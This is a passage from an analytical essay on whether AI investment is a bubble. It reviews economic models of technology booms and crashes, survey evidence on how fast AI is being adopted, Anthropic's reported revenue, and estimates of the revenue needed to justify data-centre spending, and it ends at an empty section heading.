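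Pástor and Veronesi then looked for signs of this process in two booms. They measured beta, which is how far a group of shares tends to move when other shares move by 1%. Beta should rise sharply before a switch, because the new technology's risks are spreading to the rest of the economy.

| | Internet, 1992–2005 | American railroads, 1830–1861 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta of new-technology shares | Rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 | Rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 |
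| Fall in their price | 78% (Nasdaq, 2000–2002) | 58% (1853–1857) |
| Fall in other shares | Much smaller | 34% |
| Date of the switch, according to the model | 2002 | About 1857 |

The internet evidence fits the model well. American productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, as expected after a switch. If the model's date for the switch is right, internet shares hit bottom when wide use had become certain but most of the revenue was still years away.

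The railroad evidence is weaker. The researchers had usable returns for at most five railroad companies in any month before 1848, and a banking panic in October 1857 also pushed prices down. They support their date with other milestones, such as the first railroad bridge across the Mississippi in 1856. But American railroad mileage more than tripled over the 1850s, so no single year is clearly the moment of adoption.

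### Faster adoption, bigger crash

In this model, faster adoption makes the boom and crash larger. When Pástor and Veronesi shortened the time before the adoption decision from eight years to six, prices rose higher and fell further. Investors had less time to learn about the technology, so more uncertainty remained when the whole economy came to depend on it. Prices also rose and fell more when the technology was initially more uncertain.

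This is nearly the opposite of the claim that slow adoption causes bubbles. However, adoption in the model is one decision by the whole economy, and it may come well before most customers start paying. The model also leaves out overbuilding, because people invest almost nothing in the new technology before the decision. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that the model can't explain why telecom companies laid so much unused fibre, and that irrational investors may have been partly responsible.

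Gutierrez and Ready (2026) make a more serious objection in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They reran the model with its original code and found that the crash depends on the decision having a fixed date. When they let the economy switch whenever it was best, share prices rose steadily until the switch.

Just before a fixed deadline, a little good news can change the outcome from never switching to switching immediately. Share prices then reflect all the extra risk at once. Without a deadline, the same news only brings the switch a little closer, so the risk enters prices gradually and higher expected profits outweigh it.

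Pástor and Veronesi had also tried a flexible date and reported similar results. But for that case, they showed the ratio of share prices to companies' net assets, which can fall even when shareholders make money. If a share price rises from $300 to $400 while net assets per share rise from $100 to $200, the ratio falls from 3 to 2. Gutierrez and Ready found no crash with a flexible date in any of the 16 combinations of settings they compared, although they could produce one with settings they considered implausible.

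They also checked what happened to profits in the dot-com crash. If rising risk had caused the crash, share prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. But for the Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales, profits and profit forecasts fell sharply along with share prices. The companies were doing badly, which gave investors a simpler reason to sell. Investors may have been too optimistic before the crash, or they may have made a reasonable bet that failed.

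Share prices and profits rose together at AI companies between October 2022 and December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, the risk of economy-wide adoption probably won't be the cause. They studied companies held by the five largest AI-focused funds in January 2026. This sample probably over-represents companies that had already done well, and it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private.

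Rising profits also don't rule out overpricing while companies are building data centres. A chip maker can book its profit when it sells a chip, but the buyer spreads the cost over five or six years. The two companies' combined profits can therefore rise before anyone knows whether the buyer's customers will pay enough to cover the chip's cost.

### Why people who see a bubble don't end it

Investors who know that a share is overpriced could sell it or bet against it by selling short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. If enough investors did either, the overpricing wouldn't last. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) explain in *Bubbles and Crashes* why each investor might wait.

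In their model, over-optimistic buyers keep pushing a share price up after it has passed its fundamental value. Better-informed investors notice this one after another, and none of them knows how many others have already noticed. Each has limited money and can sell only so many shares short, so the price collapses only when enough of them have sold. Anyone who sells too early misses the rest of the boom. An informed investor should therefore sell only when

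chance of a crash this month > extra gain from staying a month ÷ loss in a crash

An investor who is certain that a share is worth half its price can still have good reason to keep it. Suppose a crash would halve the price, but until then it is rising by 2% a month more than a safe investment would earn. The investor should keep the share until the chance of a crash reaches about 2% ÷ 50%, or 4% a month.

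If all the informed investors noticed the overpricing at once, they would race to sell and the bubble would end. The further apart in time they notice it, the longer the bubble can last. News can end it suddenly by giving everyone a signal to sell at the same time, so prices may fall much further than the news would justify.

Some professional investors behaved this way in the dot-com boom. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued but expected the boom to last longer. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, comparing the boom to a nine-inning baseball game. He resigned in April 2000 after large losses. The manager of Tiger, another large fund, had refused to buy technology shares, and the fund closed because it couldn't match the returns of funds that owned them.

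Short selling is even harder than staying out. Someone who sells a share short at $100 and sees it rise to $200 has lost $100, and may have to buy it back before it falls to $50. In *The intelligence is artificial*, econjared cites research showing that irrational traders can make it too expensive to bet on a fall.

When short selling is difficult, a share can be overpriced even if investors are right on average. Suppose ten people value a share at $55, $65, $75 and so on up to $145. Their average is $100. If each wants one share and there are only three for sale, the three most optimistic people will buy them for around $120. The other seven can't bet against the share, so they stay out of the market. Brunnermeier's lecture slides list such differences of belief as a separate explanation for bubbles.

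Slow adoption helps these disagreements persist. Investors can soon check a forecast of next year's revenue, but a ten-year forecast can remain plausible after several poor years, and early sales don't reliably show whether a market will be small or large. Abreu and Brunnermeier write that in past booms, sophisticated investors gradually realised that it would take a long time to put a new technology to full use, while others expected permanently faster growth.

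They offer this as background to their model and didn't test it. The model would work equally well for any asset that attracts over-optimistic buyers, including one unrelated to technology.

### Technologies with and without bubbles

To find out what causes bubbles, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch also studied technologies that didn't have one. In their book, also called *Bubbles and Crashes*, they examine 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and then test their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They found four conditions that made a bubble more likely:

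- People were unsure how anyone would make money from the technology, or who would.
- Investors could buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose success depended mainly on the technology.
- A persuasive story about the technology's future brought investors' beliefs into line.
- Many inexperienced investors were buying shares.

Slow adoption isn't one of the four factors, although uncertainty about how to make money is closely related to slow revenue. Lasers, FM radio and the refrigerant freon became major businesses without bubbles, while aircraft, transistors and broadcast radio had them, according to an article by the journalist Brian Merchant quoted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, even though it transformed the treatment of sick children.

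Radio met all of these conditions and was also among the fastest technologies to spread. In the early 1920s, nobody knew whether the profits would come from broadcasting, receivers or transmitting equipment. Department stores ran stations to attract shoppers, and RCA broadcast programmes to sell radios. Investors with very different ideas about the industry could all find shares to buy.

The telephone spread far more slowly, but most people had little chance to speculate on it. In 1879, twelve of National Bell's 338 shareholders owned 56% of the company. The others owned more than 11 shares each on average, which at face value cost three times an average worker's annual earnings (*Bubbles and Crashes*). Bell's patents also made it clearer who would profit. Limited access and strong patents didn't prevent every boom and bust, though. Bell's shares doubled in price between October 1881 and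 March 1883, then lost half their value by the summer of 1884.

The stock market itself can affect whether a new technology causes a bubble, as the history of Brush electric lighting shows. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with 12 arc lamps in April 1879, and the city's business elite financed his company. Its shares were hard to trade, and Cleveland had no bubble. The London exchange, by contrast, listed small companies and let buyers wait up to two weeks before paying. Investors in London put about £7 million into electrical companies, many of them formed to use Brush's system, in the first five months of 1882. That May, the value of the main British Brush company fell by £600,000 in three days.

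The technology was the same in both cities, so slow adoption can't explain why only London had a bubble. The bubble itself slowed adoption in London, because Parliament responded with a restrictive law that the gas companies supported. London lacked electric light well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's larger comparison is partly circular because they call a boom and bust a bubble only if many inexperienced investors took part and a clear story accompanied it. Those criteria overlap with two of their four conditions. A fairer test is whether the conditions predict booms and busts of any kind. Goldfarb and Kirsch also found technologies that met the conditions but had no bubble, and they don't claim that any condition guarantees one.

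Inexperienced investors were common in the dot-com boom. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000. But econjared doubts that individual investors trade enough, compared with institutions, to create a large and lasting AI bubble, though professionals can also copy one another.

The economist Carlota Perez thinks speculation plays a useful part in technological revolutions. According to Stratechery's summary of her 2002 account, a revolution begins with an installation period, when investors pay for a new technology and its infrastructure and their enthusiasm grows into a frenzy. After a turning point, the technology spreads through the whole economy in a deployment period. In this account, a bubble comes before wide adoption and helps to pay for it, as the telecom boom paid for fibre that later carried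 internet video.

Perez's sequence is less useful for judging when a bubble will end. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) treats the dot-com crash and the credit crash of the late 2000s as two stages of one event, equivalent to the crash of 1929. That may be right, but investors can't use the sequence to time their purchases if one turning point can include two crashes most of a decade apart.

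### What is left of the argument

The claim that slow revenue leads to a fall in values is most convincing in this form:

1. People can see that a technology works and is spreading, but they can't tell who will profit from it, how much or when.
2. Optimists bid up shares that are easy to buy and hard to bet against. It may take years for the companies' results to prove them wrong.
3. High share prices and easy credit encourage companies to build and borrow too much.
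4. Bad results or other news lead many investors to sell at once, and owners with debts lose their stakes before the revenue arrives.

This version fits radio and the internet, which both spread quickly. Investors could see people buying radios and going online, and this rapid growth made very high share prices seem plausible. In February 2000, investors valued the online toy seller eToys at $7.7 billion, although its revenue for 1999 was $30 million. Its chief executive claimed that revenue was growing by 40% a month, which would multiply it by 57 in a year.

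The last two steps can also happen without a bubble. A company that borrowed to build can run out of money if its customers come late, even if nobody overpaid. Slow revenue is therefore a more direct cause of bankruptcies than of bubbles, and a wave of bankruptcies wouldn't prove there had been a bubble.

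## Is AI being adopted and paid for faster than earlier technologies?

Generative AI reached American adults faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of almost any earlier company. But most American firms use AI little or not at all, and few of those that use it can show higher productivity. Revenue can still grow this fast because a fairly small group of customers, many of them programmers, buys a great deal.

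### How quickly people took it up

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August and November 2024, about two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nearly 40% of those aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, pictures or computer code. By comparison, about 20% of people used the internet two years after its first mass-market product, and about 20% used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model, the IBM PC. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

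Price explains part of the difference, because ChatGPT had a free version and an early personal computer was a major purchase.

AI also gained most of its lead in the first two years. In the economists' quarterly tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), use rose from 44.6% of adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 54.5% a year later. The internet grew almost as quickly from a similar level, from 41.5% of households in August 2000 to 50.4% thirteen months later. By the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of adults used generative AI.

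The tracker's figures for 2024 are several points higher than those in the original paper, so small gaps between surveys are not very informative. Bick and colleagues also note that their online panel is not a random sample, although they match it to the population by age, sex, education and income. People who answer surveys online are probably more comfortable with software than average, so the trend in these figures is more reliable than their level.

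### Why the surveys differ

The Census Bureau publishes a survey of businesses, rather than individuals, every two weeks. It covers all American employers except farms, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. Health care was slightly above average at 27.6%, despite its strict rules on patient records.

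The Census Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes longer comparisons difficult. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", which would include marketing or bookkeeping, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Because the new wording caused that jump, a chart that joins the two series gives a false impression of a surge in adoption. Willison (2026) found, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, that since October 19, 2026, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term the White House now requires, which could disrupt the series again.

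Larger companies are also more likely to use AI. Willison calculated that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI in the autumn of 2026, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Small businesses far outnumber large ones, so they pull the national figure down. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports a Census study in which 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when the researchers weighted firms by number of employees. Suppose nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 410 employees does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 82% of the workers are at a firm that does.

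The polling company Gallup asks employees about their own AI use. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. Gallup's figures from earlier in the year were 50% and 13%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. The 53% could include someone who asked a chatbot three questions all year. Employees may also use AI without telling the manager who fills in the Census form.

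Two other surveys define AI use differently. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, counted people who used AI for work at least once a month. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries whether their firms used AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts as use | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US employers except farms | Any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% | Sept–Oct 2026 |
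| Gallup, from Kemp | US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter 2026 |
| Gallup, from Kemp | US employees | At work, daily | 16% | Third quarter 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | Employed US adults, 18–64 | Generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | US adults, 18–64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 61.8% | Second quarter 2026 |
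| Lazer and colleagues | US workers, including gig workers | For work, at least monthly | 45% | Summer 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% | Published February 2026 |

Differences in definition don't fully explain why surveys of AI use disagree. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Bick and colleagues' data, shows that nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week in the second quarter of 2026. But Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports a study involving Gallup in which only 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites one survey in which use at work fell, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues found that it rose. Most of the evidence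 points to growth, but the level of use is uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

Even the lowest figure is high for a technology four years after its first popular product. American factories began using electric motors around 1883, but in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for their machinery. The comparison favors AI, however, because the motor figure measures how much work motors did, while a firm can count as an AI user after one employee uses AI to draft an email.

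### How much they use it, and with what effect

Measures of how intensively people use AI are much lower. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. According to the Stanford lab, nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day.

A small share of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. In the survey of 38,375 adults by Lazer and colleagues, 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24% saved between one and eight hours, and 55% did not use AI regularly. The study of programmers who felt faster but got less done suggests that people are poor at judging how much time a tool saves them, so the split between workers is more informative than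 the number of hours.

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percent a year. For comparison, American factory productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms in the Census survey saw no change in employment from AI, while 2.3% saw an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

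Another survey of American executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than cutting costs. If so, they may take longer to appear in a firm's accounts, because the firm first has to find buyers for a new product.

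National statistics show a similar pattern. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, concluded that AI's effect on American productivity was still small. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the improvement came before generative AI spread. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, but data on output and jobs showed few signs of a broad change.

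The small effects so far don't show whether larger ones will follow. The surveys mostly cover models from 2025 and early 2026, and firms can look less productive for a while as they redesign their work. But the figures would look the same if AI were of little use to most firms.

### Revenue in the accounts

Anthropic's revenue is easier to check than most, because the company published its accounts in the *Form S-1* (2026) it filed on October 26 to register shares for public sale. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives figures with page references to the filing. ChatGPT wrote that analysis, but its total for the first half of 2026 matches the one in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

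| Period | Anthropic's recognised revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

Anthropic sold more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) cites the third-quarter figure from Bloomberg in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and calls growth of 45% in three months a slowdown. He attributes the slowdown to a weak period for Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's, and adds that customers may also use less AI in the summer.

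OpenAI's revenue is known only from press reports. It tripled to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), which cites The Information. That was about a fifth more than Anthropic's revenue, but OpenAI's was growing much more slowly.

The hyperscalers mix AI sales with much larger cloud, advertising and software businesses, so outsiders have to estimate their AI revenue. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports two estimates, one from Bernstein and Cummings and one from Goldman Sachs. In both, the hyperscalers' AI revenue is well short of what their spending requires.

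### Why run rates were twice as high

Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, almost twice the $4.6 billion it recognised for the year. The same thing had happened in earlier years, as run rates from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* show:

| Year | Run rate around the end of the year | Recognised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
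| 2023 | $87 million | $41 million | 2.1 |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $386 million | 2.6 |
| 2025 | $9 billion | $4.585 billion | 2.0 |

A run rate ignores the smaller months earlier in the year, and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. If it had risen in a straight line, the year's revenue would have been the average of the two, or $5 billion. With the same percentage growth every month, it would have been

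($9 billion − $1 billion) ÷ ln(9) = $3.6 billion

The actual figure lies between the two, so fast growth is enough to explain the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives a run rate of $4 billion for July 2025, which also fits.

Mistaking run rate for recognised revenue makes revenue seem to have arrived sooner than it did. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in mid-2025, Dario Amodei said he had forecast $100 million of revenue for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, and that Anthropic had reached both. Anthropic's recognised revenue was less than half the forecast in each year, so he was probably thinking of run rates.

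Run rates can also hide a slowdown. Peck reports that Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, monthly sales barely grew over the summer, and most of the 45% increase in revenue over the previous quarter came from growth before the end of June.

### Faster than earlier companies?

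When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Andrew Rocco of Zacks Investment Research said, "We've never seen a company that's able to grow this fast", according to Global Rift. Anthropic did grow far faster than earlier internet companies. Google's annual accounts show that its revenue took eight years to grow from $0.44 billion in 2002 to $29.3 billion in 2010. Amazon's revenue took twelve years to grow from $0.61 billion in 1998 to $34.2 billion in 2010. Anthropic's revenue grew from $0.39 billion in 2024 to $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference.

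One company, the vaccine maker Moderna, briefly grew faster. Its revenue rose from $60 million in 2019 to $18.5 billion in 2021, when governments were buying its Covid vaccine, then fell to $6.8 billion by 2023, after the emergency had ended. Businesses are more likely to need AI every year than governments were to need emergency vaccines, but Moderna's history shows that very fast growth doesn't guarantee lasting sales.

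Whole industries have usually taken longer too. Total American online advertising revenue took 14 years to grow from $267 million in 1996 to about $26 billion in 2010.

Anthropic had some advantages over these businesses. Its customers already had computers, internet connections and accounts with the cloud companies that resell its models. It could also rent data centres instead of building its own, although it has had to promise very large payments.

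### Who is paying

Businesses that pay by usage accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Individual subscriptions bring in a much smaller share than Anthropic's best-known product, a chatbot, might suggest.

Programming was the first big market. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, went on sale to the public in mid-2025 and reached $1 billion of annualised revenue within six months. By February 2026 it was at over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion run rate. Coding's full share was larger, because other companies' coding tools also run on Anthropic's models. Amodei said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that coding had grown fastest mainly because programmers are early adopters who know the people building AI. He thought slower adopters such as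 banks and insurers could also get billions of dollars of value from existing models.

Two customers each supplied about $550 million, or 12%, of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. The filing doesn't name them, but some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer models from Anthropic's competitors. If the guess is right, almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year came from companies that resold AI and could switch to another supplier.

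Adding up AI companies' revenue overstates what customers spend, because some of the companies resell what they buy from others. Suppose a programmer pays $20 for a coding tool. The tool's maker pays Anthropic $15 for the model, and Anthropic pays a cloud company $8 for computing. The three companies report $43 of revenue between them, but the customer spent only $20. The $8 payment is realistic, since Franzen reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Much of that went to hyperscalers, which can count it as their own AI revenue.

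Some of the money AI companies spend also comes from the companies they buy from. 程 points out that the same few companies are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and competitors. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI laboratory and the laboratory spends it on that company's data centres, the cloud company's revenue rises by $1 billion without any money from an outside customer. This was a smaller concern for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, partly because of the timing of payments. OpenAI used up $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, so investors were in effect paying some of its bills. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the industry's revenue is circular in this way.

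### Fast revenue from shallow use

Revenue has not lagged far behind capability at the leading AI laboratories. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and Anthropic now sells more in a month than it did in all of 2025. But even sales of $67 billion a year are only about 0.2% of American economic output, so a company can grow at record speed while most firms hardly use its product.

Much of the growth has come from customers buying more. By September 2026, customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much, according to Hetzscholdt. About 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Franzen adds that more than 1,900 had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. If a quarter of America's roughly six million employers use AI, that is about 1.5 million employers, most of which must be spending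 very little.

That leaves a lot of room for growth if ordinary firms start to use AI as heavily as software companies do. It also means revenue depends on customers who are unusually quick to change. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). These customers move to a better model within weeks and could move to a competitor's just as quickly.

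Few of Anthropic's customers have committed to staying. Kahn reports that many of the company's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that it has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum for several years. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it had sold in the previous three months.

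## How much must AI earn, and by when, to justify the spending?

Six of the biggest spenders on AI need roughly $400 billion to $630 billion a year in AI revenue for the next six years to justify what they have already spent. Their AI revenue in 2026 is about $180 billion. If they also build everything they plan to, the AI industry will probably need between $2.4 trillion and $3 trillion a year by 2030. Other published figures vary from $1.4 trillion to almost $19 trillion, mostly because some are yearly and some are totals, and they cover different amounts of spending.

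### How large is the investment?

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, starts with the cost of a single large data centre. A campus that draws 200 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. It costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the building and $0.4 billion on the power supply. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, therefore costs about $41 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032:

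183 × $41 billion = $7.5 trillion

By then they will also have spent a lot on projects due to open later. Including that spending brings the total for 2025–2032 to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year.

That is a larger share than in earlier American investment booms. The figures for railroads and telecoms below come from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, and those for electrification and highways come from the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper.

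| Investment | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

The comparison makes AI look somewhat larger than it should. Van Nieuwerburgh told an interviewer that he assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes computing equipment, which is about two-thirds of the cost. Without that equipment, AI's share would be about 1.2%, close to that of telecoms.

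Most of the $10.3 trillion is also still a forecast. The five main hyperscalers spent more than $400 billion on capital projects of all kinds in 2025, equivalent to about 1.3% of American GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, about 2.5% of GDP and more than their operations bring in.

Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the AI building boom has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because American companies import most of the equipment (Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*). The boom won't make AI's customers much richer, so they will have to pay for AI mainly out of the gains they get from using it.

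### From chip sales to required revenue

In 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, popularised a quick way to turn AI spending into a revenue target. He called the result "AI's $600B question". He started with about $150 billion a year of Nvidia chip sales. He doubled that because chips were about half the cost of a data centre, including its energy. Then he doubled it again, because the companies that use the computing to sell AI products need a margin of about 50%:

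$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

This is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their working lives. The industry needs that much every year only if it keeps buying the same number of chips. If purchases have instead been doubling every year, and each chip earns its share evenly over five years, the industry needs only about $233 billion in the year it buys $150 billion of chips, because most of its chips are new. The remaining revenue must still come in later years.

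The consulting firm Bain uses an even simpler rule, that capital expenditure should be about a quarter of revenue. In 2025 it expected data-centre investment to reach up to $500 billion a year by 2030 (Mitchell, 2025, *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend*). Under Bain's rule, spending $500 billion a year would require $2 trillion in annual revenue. Bain found that the industry would still fall $800 billion a year short, even after counting the money AI would save companies (Bain & Company, 2025, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend*).

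A year later, Bain's target had tripled to $6 trillion of annual revenue, according to *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026). Bain now expected investment to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. It used the same ratio of investment to revenue, 25%, so the whole increase came from higher spending. It thought existing consumer and business markets could supply up to $1.8 trillion, leaving $4.2 trillion to come from new ones, such as AI in search, self-driving vehicles, robots and new medicines.

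### What six companies need to earn

Bernstein and Cummings use a discounted cash flow model, rather than a fixed ratio, to work out how much revenue would justify each year's AI spending. They study six companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) that together have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and made $277 billion in AI revenue.

To break even, the six companies need another $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years. To earn as good a return as they get from their existing businesses, they need $3.8 trillion. The break-even figure is twice the $1.2 trillion they spent. If capital costs 10% a year, repaying that sum in six equal yearly instalments takes $276 billion a year, or about $1.65 trillion in all. The total of $2.4 trillion is plausible because the revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and taxes.

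Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the six companies need to make $520 billion to $850 billion in the next year alone, three to four and a half times what they are making this year. After that, about $380 billion to $590 billion a year would be enough if they bought no more chips.

The post also describes the task as a 13- to 45-fold increase in AI revenue within six years, which is easy to misread. The smaller multiple seems to compare six years of future revenue with one year of current revenue, because 13 times this year's revenue is about $2.3 trillion, nearly as much as the companies need over all six years to break even. If so, they don't need to sell 13 times as much every year to pay for what they have already bought.

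The totals are much larger if the six companies carry out their plans. Analysts expect them to spend $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that they would need to earn $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower figure is about what the six companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years. The amount needed would be even higher without circular revenue from AI laboratories that the six partly own.

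### Why Goldman Sachs is more hopeful

Goldman Sachs studied the same six companies in September 2026 and thought their targets were within reach. It looked only at the $1.73 trillion it expects them to spend in 2026 and 2027, which would buy about 41 gigawatts of computing. 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, a Chinese account of the bank's report, gives enough detail to rebuild the yearly requirement:

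- Depreciation comes to $276 billion, with $1.21 trillion of computing equipment written off over five years and $518 billion of land and buildings over 15.
- Running costs come to $34 billion, at $836 million a gigawatt.
- Profit before tax has to be $164 billion, to leave about $130 billion after tax.

These add up to $474 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion from 2028 through 2030. Goldman describes the result as a 15% return on invested capital, but $130 billion is 15% of $863 billion, only half of what the companies will have spent. Using a smaller figure can be justified because depreciation reduces the amount still invested, but it makes the target easier to hit.

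Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Assumption | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|
| As Goldman has it | $474 billion |
| Companies only cover their costs | $310 billion |
| Chips last three years instead of five | $636 billion |
| A 15% return on the full $1.73 trillion | $639 billion |

Another Goldman team estimated that the largest AI infrastructure companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). That is very close to the figure here for covering costs.

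The first of Goldman's two main reasons for optimism is the amount customers have already promised to buy. In mid-2026 the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $1.69 trillion of orders still to deliver, up 152% in a year. To earn the target return, the three companies need about $1 trillion between 2028 and 2030, which equals 59% of those orders. But some of the orders are for things other than cloud computing, and many come from a few AI laboratories that depend on investors' money to pay for them.

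The other reason is that computing is currently expensive. Goldman's target is $11.6 billion a year for each gigawatt. Morgan Stanley assumes a gigawatt of chips rents for $22.9 billion a year, so rents could fall by almost half before the owner missed the target. 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) also reports that prices are well above Goldman's long-run assumption. That margin is reassuring, but today's prices reflect a shortage that the companies are spending $1.73 trillion to end.

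Goldman expects AI investment over the next 18 months to earn good returns overall, according to 钛媒体's *AI算力投资年化ROIC达15%？*. This forecast excludes about $3 trillion of commitments that don't yet appear on the companies' balance sheets and the $4.14 trillion Goldman expects them to spend between 2028 and 2030. It therefore covers less than a third of the spending Goldman forecasts for 2026 to 2030. Bernstein and Cummings's larger total includes plans for all five years.

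### Comparing the estimates

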